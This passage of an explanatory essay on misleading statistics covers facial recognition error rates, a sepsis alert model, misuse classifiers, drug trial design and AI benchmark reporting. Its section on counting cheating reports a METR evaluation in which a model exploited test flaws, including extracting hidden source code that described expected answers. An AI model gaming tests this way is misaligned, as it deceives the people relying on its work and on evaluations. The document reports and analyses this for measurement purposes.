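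Researchers at the University of Essex studied six of the Met's early facial recognition trials and found that 81% of flagged suspects were false matches. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reported this alongside the Met's own error rate of roughly 1 in 1,000. The Essex study also found that, of the 22 alerts that led officers to stop someone, 14 (64%) were wrong.

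The Metropolitan Police's more recent *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. Its rows add up to 17 false alerts among about 2,880 alerts and 4.65 million faces. The table shows these totals beside those for some other deployments. The number of alerts for 2024–25 comes from Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

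| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| All Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| All Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Harlesden, 9 April 2026 | 5,998 | 9 | 1 | 0.017% | 11% |
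| Rail stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

Critics measure the Met's false alerts as a share of all its alerts. That rate used to make the Met look terrible, but in 2026 only about 1 alert in 170 was false. The Met also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and Big Brother Watch complained in 2023 that the force sometimes recorded matches as true without checking. Even if all 50 were wrong, about 98% of the alerts would still have been right.

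A critic's choice of figures can mislead too. In May 2023, Big Brother Watch said that 85% of the Met's matches had been false, which was correct for all deployments since 2016 combined. But 95 of the 150 false matches came from a single event, the Notting Hill Carnival of 2017. For deployments from the start of 2022, the group's table lists 3 false matches and 16 true ones.

#### The rail trial

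The last row of the table comes from a trial by a different force, the British Transport Police, at London railway stations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests. Big Brother Watch (2026) called this a "100% fail rate". On the Met's preferred measure, the trial had a lower error rate than the Met's own deployments.

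Neither figure is much use for judging the software. With a single alert, the share of false alerts could only have been 0% or 100%. The base rate was also probably very low because, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, the force had deliberately set a high bar for how serious an offender had to be to go on the list. The Met's cameras, by contrast, produced about one true alert for every 1,600 faces. Finding nobody at the stations could mean that nobody on the list walked past or that the software missed everyone on the list who did, and the trial's counts cannot show which.

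#### Why both figures are legitimate

The best defence of the Met's measure is that ordinary passers-by can use it to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake. It also allows a fairer comparison between places, because it hardly depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. The share of alerts that are false matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert, and to a police chief deciding whether the alerts are worth the officers' time.

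A force that publishes only its false alert rate, as a share of faces scanned, can tell the truth and still leave its officers badly informed. The College of Policing's guidance says this rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. At exactly 0.1%, the 4.65 million faces the Met scanned in 2026 would have produced about 4,650 false alerts, compared with roughly 2,860 true ones. The force would have met the guideline even though more than 60% of its alerts were wrong.

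At the single deployment in Harlesden, one of the nine alerts officers received was false, or 11%, but the Met's table gives the error rate as 0.016%. The entry for Uxbridge on 1 October gives a rate of 0.00008% for one false alert among 12,308 faces, which should be 0.008%. Somebody seems to have put a percentage sign after a plain fraction, making the rate look a hundred times lower. This is probably an honest mistake, and anyone can correct it because the Met also publishes the counts.

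A true alert means only that the person was on the watchlist, so 99% precision does not mean that 99% of alerts found someone wanted for arrest. The Met's list includes people who must obey court orders as well as people it wants to arrest, and its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met can reply that checking whether a convicted stalker is obeying a court order is a proper use of the system, and in one of its examples such a check led to a man's imprisonment.

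### Moving the threshold

A police force or developer can make almost any of these figures look better by changing the threshold. Suppose the software in the opening example can run at three settings, again with 100,000 passers-by and 10 wanted people.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
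| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.001% | 6 | 1 | 86% |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes 999 false alarms and misses between three and four more wanted people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the false alarms do and who the wanted people are. It surely is worthwhile if they are shoplifters. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live face recognition, suggested that police might lower the threshold during an ongoing terrorist attack. No law or formal policy in Britain requires a particular threshold.

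Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and each row of the table is one point on it. A better product has a higher curve: it finds more of the wanted people at the same false positive rate. If a rival finds 80% of wanted people with a false positive rate of 0.01%, it has lower sensitivity than the middle setting but also fewer false alarms, so those two points alone cannot show which product is better. Each developer could advertise the measure on which its own product does better. A fair comparison holds one error rate constant and measures the other, as NIST does.

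British police figures on face recognition mostly cover false alerts, not missed matches. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the rate of false positives as the main measure of the technology's accuracy. The Met's deployment table has columns for true and false alerts but none for people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, because the force cannot know about them. The College of Policing explains that a force can measure sensitivity only by adding its own staff or other known people to a watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting how often the system detects them. It also warns that pursuing sensitivity too hard could produce more false alerts than a force can handle.

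The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Met's software. Computer Weekly reported that the false positive rate was 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The sensitivity at the threshold used, 0.60, was 89%. Using a smaller watchlist is therefore another way to improve the false positive rate, because each extra face is another chance to match a stranger.

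The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of about 18,000. If the laboratory's false alert rate still applied and rose in proportion to the watchlist, 4.65 million faces would have produced about 1,400 false alerts in 2026, but the Met recorded 17. The higher threshold probably accounts for much of the difference. It must also have reduced sensitivity, unless the software has improved enough to compensate, and the deployment figures do not show by how much. The Met's very low false alert rate is good for people who are not on the watchlist, but it is weak evidence of how many people on the watchlist the cameras catch.

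Low thresholds can also affect some groups more than others. The laboratory found more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where black people were more likely than white or Asian people to be affected by one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital alarms have the same problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed and checked the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

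Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Because the AUC covers every threshold, a developer cannot improve it by picking a convenient one. But it takes no account of the base rate, so a hospital cannot tell from it what share of the alarms will be false.

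*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than Epic's figures were.

They also worked out what staff would experience at a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis. Putting these figures and the exact base rate of 6.6% into the formula gives

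precision = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 12%

An alarm was only about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, and it raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%. If staff responded only to each patient's first alarm, they would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it during their stay. If they responded every time the score was high, and wanted to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have had to examine 109 patients for each case. Many of the correct alarms were also redundant, because doctors were already treating the patient. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

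The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's authors said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. The author considered these codes imprecise and not what matters to a patient or a hospital. The disagreement is therefore about which cases count as positives, and an AUC of 0.83 can be correct under one definition but unhelpful under another.

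Michigan's patients might have been unusually hard to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study across several hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The formula gives higher precision when the base rate rises, but it holds sensitivity and the false positive rate constant, and in practice both change with the patients. It may be easy to distinguish a septic patient from someone recovering from a knee operation, and much harder to distinguish one from a cancer patient with a fever. Hospitals with many difficult patients therefore have both a higher base rate and a less reliable model.

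In 2022, Epic released a reworked version of its sepsis model with a different definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This addresses the main weakness found in outside tests, but it also means that a single published figure can no longer describe the model's performance at every hospital.

### Screening AI conversations for misuse

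AI companies use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to misuse their models, and nearly all the conversations these classifiers check are harmless. In 2025, Anthropic reported results for a set of classifiers designed to stop people getting help with dangerous weapons. In an automated test, the classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They raised the model's refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

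An increase of 0.38 percentage points is negligible to the average customer. But suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 comes from someone really seeking help with a weapon. (Both numbers are illustrative, since the true rate of misuse is hard to know.) The classifiers would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations and about 38,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 400 blocked conversations would be dangerous.

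How much these false positives matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the model just declines to answer, 38,000 people are annoyed, and most of them can rephrase the question. If the company closed their accounts or reported them to the police, the same classifier would be intolerable. The average also hides how unevenly false alarms are spread among users. A virology student might trigger a weapons classifier every week, while few people asking for recipes ever will.

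Developers can improve precision by adding a second, more careful check for flagged conversations. If it cleared 99% of the harmless ones and caught 90% of the dangerous ones, about 380 false alarms and 86 correct ones would remain, and precision would rise from 0.25% to 18%. Police officers look at each alert before they stop anyone for the same reason. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because the virology student's question will probably look suspicious to both.

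### What a count of zero can show

Some developers report no errors at all. How impressive that is depends on how many chances the system had to make one. The 3/n limit applied earlier to Clearview's 834 searches is known as the rule of three, and it comes from asking how high the true error rate could be before a perfect result became surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent tries is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% gives

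(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one error would have been more than 95%.

In November 2025, immigration officers used live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in Wales. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts, against a target rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. Under the rule, the upper limit on the false alert rate is three divided by 7,500, or 0.04%, so the trial is good evidence that the system met its target. It is no evidence that the system matched the Met's rate of 0.0003%, which is about a hundred times lower than that limit. To support that rate with a perfect result, the officers would have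 had to scan a million faces.

The rule's limit is less reassuring when the number of tries is small. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* states that more than three million faces produced just 12 false alerts in a year and that none of them led to an arrest. Only the 12 people wrongly flagged could have been wrongly arrested as a result, so the number of tries for the arrest claim is 12, not three million. The approximation is a little too high for so few tries, and the exact equation gives a limit of 22%. The record is therefore consistent with officers making an arrest on anywhere from none to about one in five false alerts.

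Small numbers also make bias harder to assess. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black, and that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten is a small sample, but whether chance could easily explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was 40% and everyone was equally likely to be wrongly flagged, eight or more out of ten would happen only about once in 80 times. If it was half, that would happen about once in 18. A real imbalance may not come from the software alone. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the watchlist is disproportionately made up of people from ethnic minorities, which could produce more false matches among people who resemble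 them.

The rule of three also assumes that the tries are independent, which they seldom are. A port worker who walks past the same camera every morning for a week counts as several faces, but if he resembles nobody on the watchlist, he is unlikely to trigger an alert on any of those days. The 7,500 faces at Holyhead therefore amounted to fewer than 7,500 independent tries, so the true limit is somewhat higher than 0.04%.

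## Unequal comparisons and favourable scoring rules

Most announcements claim that the developer's product beats another, and the developer sets up the test for both. In an unequal comparison, the developer gives its own product advantages that the comparator does not get, such as a better dose, more attempts or more computing time. A scoring rule is favourable when the developer chooses it from several defensible rules because it gives a better number. Outsiders can rarely prove this motive, but they can often work out how much the number would change under another rule.

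### Drugs that beat each other

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer antipsychotics for schizophrenia and running trials against each other's drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of such trials from journals and conferences. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them.

The team took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had sponsored each trial then judged which drug the abstract favoured. They agreed on every abstract and picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%), including 19 of the 21 that were peer-reviewed.

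If each sponsor had an even chance of winning, 27 or more wins out of 30 would happen about four times in a million. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. Two drugs cannot each be better than the other overall, so the high success rate cannot be explained only by companies paying for trials when their drug really is better. Each drug can still be better in some respect, so two honest trials could disagree if one measured symptoms and the other weight gain. Heres and colleagues doubted the value of comparing weight gain between a drug known to cause little and one known to cause a lot, because the sponsor can predict which will win.

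#### How a trial can handicap the rival

Two members of the team, who did know the sponsors, read the full reports for features that could have helped the sponsor's drug. The simplest was the dose of the rival drug. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. The manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Olanzapine doses were often too low. Several trials stopped at 15 mg, which could make the drug look less effective, because Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg the most effective dose.

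The speed of the dose increase also matters. Doctors have to raise risperidone to the intended dose in steps, but they can start olanzapine at its intended dose. If the steps take two weeks of a six-week trial, patients on risperidone spend a third of the trial below the intended dose. Raising the dose faster does not solve the problem, because it makes side effects more likely.

A trial could also favour a new drug by including patients who had not responded to the older one. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it, so some patients would already have tried it without success. Trial reports seldom recorded whether such patients were excluded.

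Some trials were non-inferiority trials, which aim to show only that the sponsor's drug is not much worse than its rival. This often takes fewer patients than showing that it is better. The researchers must decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. In two of the trials, a drug could qualify with just over 60% of the rival's effect. Suppose the limit is 60% and the sponsor's drug is estimated to achieve 80% of the rival's reduction in symptoms, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 95%. Because the whole interval is above 60%, the sponsor can truthfully report that its drug is non-inferior, even though the interval is also entirely below 100%, which is good evidence that the drug is worse.

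Another design followed only the patients who had responded to treatment in the first weeks. Suppose 100 patients take each drug. Drug A helps 60, of whom 42 are still well a year later, and drug B helps 40, of whom 32 are still well. B looks better in the follow-up, with 80% still well compared with 70% for A, even though more of the 100 patients who started on A are still well. Heres and colleagues thought this design might be acceptable for studying relapse but misleading as a measure of how well a drug works.

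The paper shows that sponsors' drugs nearly always won and that many trials had features that could help them win, but it does not prove that any of these features changed a result. It calls its analysis speculative and says that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could test that feature's effect. It describes most of the problems as subtle and not the result of an attempt to mislead. The earliest risperidone trials, for example, probably began before anyone knew the best dose. The sponsored trials were also often better run than the others, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

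### More attempts for one model

AI developers publish tables comparing their new model's benchmark scores with those of rival models. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the testers combine the answers.

The most generous method counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

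P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model is right 30% of the time and gets eight attempts at each task, it fails all eight with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so it solves about 94% of the tasks. A rival that is right 50% of the time and gets one attempt scores 50%. A table of these results would show the worse model ahead by 44 points.

The figure of 94% assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, eight attempts still give 30%. Real models fall somewhere in between. (Testing eight versions of a model and publishing only the best is a different practice, since here every attempt comes from the same model.)

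*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports two scores for a model based on o1 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under the same limit as human contestants, 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI published both results and explained the difference, but a table with only the second would have made the model appear to perform at gold-medal level under contest rules, when its result under those rules was about average.

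Extra attempts help when the user can easily recognise the right answer. A programmer with good automatic checks can let a model try eight times and keep whichever version passes, but eight different diagnoses don't help a patient who can't tell which one is right.

#### Voting over many answers

In a majority vote, testers ask the model the same question many times and submit its most common answer. This is less generous than giving credit if any attempt is right, because testers can pick the most common answer without knowing the correct one, but it can still raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will get about 19 votes on average and each wrong answer about 6 at most, so the vote will almost certainly be correct. But if the model gives the same wrong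 answer half the time, that answer will get about 32 votes and the right one will usually lose.

Voting helps more on some tests than on others. It raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 74.4% to 83.3%, according to the same OpenAI page. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting added only 0.7 points, and the score on the biology questions fell slightly. OpenAI also generated 1,000 answers to each AIME problem and chose among them with a learned scoring system, which brought the score to 93%.

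#### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI announced Grok 3 and reported that the model scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. The score came from a vote over 64 answers, which xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) disclosed with the label "cons@64" (consensus at 64). xAI's chart compared such scores with a rival's score from a single attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers.

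| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

With one attempt each, OpenAI's model scored higher than both of xAI's. It would have needed another 6.7 points from voting to match Grok 3's highest score. Voting had added about 9 points to Grok 3 mini's score, and about the same to o1's on the previous year's exam, so OpenAI's model might well have gained enough, although gains are harder to make near the top of the scale.

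Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that this was "completely wrong" and that "we just used the same method you guys used", as LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reported. He had a point about the style of chart, since OpenAI's chart for o1 had shown the score for one attempt as a solid bar, with a shaded extension for a vote over 64 attempts. But OpenAI showed both scores for all three models it compared. Data Phoenix adds that when OpenAI later mixed the two methods, it gave the vote to its older model, o1, to show that the new o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's put its rival's model at a disadvantage.

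### Tools, helpers and better instructions

A developer can also give its own model more help than rival models get. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that runs several copies of the model together, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. The difference between the 44.4% score and a rival's unaided score would mostly reflect the tools and extra copies.

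The setup used to test a model can raise its score more than the new model itself does. R&D World reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark, just above the 88.0 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In "ultra mode", which divides the work among subordinate agents, it reached 91.9. Of the 3.9-point gain over GPT-5.5, the new model accounts for 0.8 points and the mode for 3.1. OpenAI itself warned against this kind of comparison in a note in *Introducing GPT‑5*, saying that the model's AIME results with tools should not be compared directly with those of models that had none.

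A smaller difference in testing can still decide which model wins when scores are close. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on a popular set of multiple-choice questions. Chan noticed that GPT-4o had been told to reason step by step, while the other models had not. Without those instructions it scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. In its caption, OpenAI described how it had tested GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

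### Rules that change the score

Even when both products face the same test under the same conditions, somebody has to turn their answers into a score.

#### Leaving tasks out

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that it later abandoned. The score covered only 477 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 and says they could not run on the company's systems.

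A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 357. If the missing 23 tasks counted as failures, its score would be 357 out of 500, or 71.4%. OpenAI published this kind of adjustment in April, when *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said that GPT‑4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1%. The GPT-5 announcement did not include one.

OpenAI had listed the same 23 tasks in April, which is good evidence that it did not leave them out to suit GPT-5. Other testers also left tasks out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic had used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that Epoch, a research group, used 484. It was fair to compare GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model if both attempted the same 477 tasks, but not with a rival that had attempted all 500.

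In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it had fixed the problem and would now report results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%. That is 364 tasks solved, about seven more than before. If GPT-5's performance on the other 477 tasks had not changed, it solved about 30% of the 23 that OpenAI had previously left out, and omitting them had raised its score by about two points.

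#### Reading and grading the answers

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but in an unexpected format. A program that searches for a fixed pattern will mark the answer wrong, while a second language model that reads the whole reply will mark it right.

The GPT-4.1 announcement shows how much this can matter. OpenAI disclosed only in a footnote that, on GPQA Diamond, switching from the simple program to a language model changed GPT-4.1's score by less than a point but raised the older GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%. The main table gives GPT-4o 46.0% and GPT-4.1 66.3%, a gap of about 20 points. With the more forgiving method for both, the gap would be about 12.

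In one case in the same announcement, the change worked against the new model. MultiChallenge tests whether a model can keep track of instructions over a long conversation, and a language model normally grades the answers. OpenAI found that the standard grader, GPT-4o, often made mistakes, and that its o3-mini model was more accurate. With the new grader, GPT-4.1's score rose from 38.3% to 46.2%, but GPT-4o's rose more, from 27.8% to 39.9%, so the new model's lead fell from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI published both sets of scores and used the standard grader's for its headline, which gave GPT-4.1 a lower score but a larger lead. By the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI was using only o3-mini's grades.

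#### Choosing the statistics

Drug trials involve a similar choice about patients who drop out. Researchers can carry each dropout's last recorded score forward to the end of the trial, or analyse only the patients who stayed. Heres and colleagues warned that when the first method shows no significant difference, researchers may present the second method's result in detail as the trial's significant finding. They recommended that researchers state in the trial's protocol which patients they will count.

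A stricter rule can also favour the developer, if the developer would prefer to find no effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. It treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, used a threshold for statistical significance five times stricter than usual, and reported no significant effect. This kind of correction guards against false positives, because five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one. But Chan argued that OpenAI was really asking one question, whether the model helped people complete the whole task, and that the combined improvement among experts was significant.

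### How to count cheating

The largest effect of a scoring rule in a recent AI evaluation comes from a test run by METR, not by the model's developer. The test measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

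METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in every case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so GPT-5.6 Sol is either somewhat behind that model or far ahead of it, depending on the estimate used.

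The effect is so large partly because a time horizon is a length of time, not a percentage of tasks solved. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. Adding 10 points to its success rate at every length would double its horizon, and adding 40 points would multiply it by 16. A few disputed attempts can also change the result greatly, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

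Each rule has some justification. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense, since a customer who asks for working software does not want a program that only fools the checks. But the model might have succeeded honestly in some of those attempts if the loophole had been closed, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of software skill, though finding the loophole takes some ability.

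METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions. A developer running the same test on its own could have published only the estimate from the scoring rule it liked best, with a reasonable argument for that rule. Changing the test might also have changed the amount of cheating, since METR believes the rate depends partly on the prompts and task wording.

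### When equal settings are unfair

Treating both products identically can also be unfair. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline at the time recommended 2 to 8 mg of risperidone a day and 300 to 800 mg of quetiapine, so patients who took 5 mg of each would get a normal dose of risperidone and almost no quetiapine. Even a sensible fixed dose for each drug is artificial, because doctors adjust doses to suit the patient. A fair trial uses each drug as a competent doctor would, so somebody has to decide what competent use is.

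There is no natural amount of computing time to allow an AI model in a test. A comparison that gives each model one attempt can still be unequal, because one model may spend much longer on its attempt than another. During the Grok 3 dispute, a commentator on X complained that OpenAI's single-attempt score for o3-mini came from its "high" setting, which uses more computing time.

Testers could instead compare models at equal cost. Suppose one model charges $1 per attempt and is right 60% of the time, while another charges 10 cents and is right 30% of the time. Ten attempts with the cheaper model cost $1, and the formula gives a 97% chance that at least one is right. That makes it the better buy for someone who can check the answers automatically, but someone who needs the first answer to be right would do better with the $1 model.

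Instructions raise the same difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. It did not give the prompt to o3, and defended the difference by saying that the prompt "did not benefit o3". If so, using it for both models would not have helped o3, and using it for neither would have understated what GPT-5 could do. This is a good defence if OpenAI tried equally hard to find a prompt that suited o3, but it did not discuss whether it had. Chan gives an older example. Reasoning step by step usually improves a model's answers, but it often made those of Google's PaLM worse. Requiring it of every model would therefore have penalised PaLM, and forbidding it would have penalised most of PaLM's rivals.

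SWE-bench deals with this by publishing two rankings. One accepts any AI coding system, with whatever tools its makers have built around the model. The other, called "Bash Only", is meant to compare the language models directly. The first is more useful to a company choosing a finished coding assistant, and the second to a programmer who plans to build one. Testing models with a common set of tools can also show how small the differences between them are. As of September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% with the same tools. The gap between first and third is four tasks out of 500, and leaving out 23 tasks could easily reverse it.

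For drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the rival company to propose the dose range and the schedule for increasing the dose, since it knows its own drug best. An AI developer can similarly use the scores its rivals publish for their own models, as Anthropic often does. In August 2026, xAI went further in its table for Grok 4.6, using the best score it could find for each rival, from the rival's own report or another public source (Onyx Digital Intelligence, *The table was honest*, 2026). Other companies' models led on seven of the ten benchmarks. The scores may still have come from different tools and settings, but the rule for choosing them favoured xAI's competitors.

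## Reporting only the successes

A developer can run every test fairly and still mislead people through selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish according to how favourable they are. It can leave out whole studies, or publish a study but change which outcome it presents as the main one. It can also test many versions of a product and publish only the highest score, a practice called best-of-N selection. The published figures may all be correct, so finding the problem requires comparing them with the results the developer kept back. For most products no outsider has those results, but antidepressants sold in the United States are an exception.

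### Leaving out whole studies

Before a company can sell a new drug in the US, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, so its reviewers know which main outcome the company originally chose. The psychiatrist Erick Turner has used these files as the full record and compared them with what doctors could read in journals.

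His first study, published in 2008, covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) to be positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 appeared in a form that matched the FDA's judgment. Of the 51 trials that journals published, 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked.

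If journals had published the same 51 trials but described each one as the FDA did, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. By this rough estimate, omitting trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and presenting the published ones favourably raised it to 94%.

Leaving out failed trials also makes a drug that works look better than it is. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. Suppose the true effect size is 0.24, and each trial gives the drug to 150 patients and a placebo to another 150. Chance will typically shift a trial's result by about 0.12 (the square root of 2 ÷ 150) in either direction. A trial succeeds, meaning its result is statistically significant, only if the measured effect size is above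 about 0.23. About 55% of trials will succeed, and their average effect size will be about 0.32. A company that published only these trials would overstate the benefit by about a third, even if it reported each result accurately.

In the same example, 45% of the trials fail even though the drug works, so a failed trial does not prove that a drug is useless. A company might sincerely regard such a trial as a fluke and see little point in writing it up. Journals may also reject papers with disappointing results, so a company has not necessarily tried to hide a trial that goes unpublished.

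*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 that the FDA did not judge positive, journals reported seven in agreement with the FDA and two more favourably than the FDA had. The other six were not published.

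Five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone. The journals contained two vilazodone trials, both positive, while the FDA's files contained seven, five of which had failed. The effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. One review article called the five missing trials "astonishingly unfavorable".

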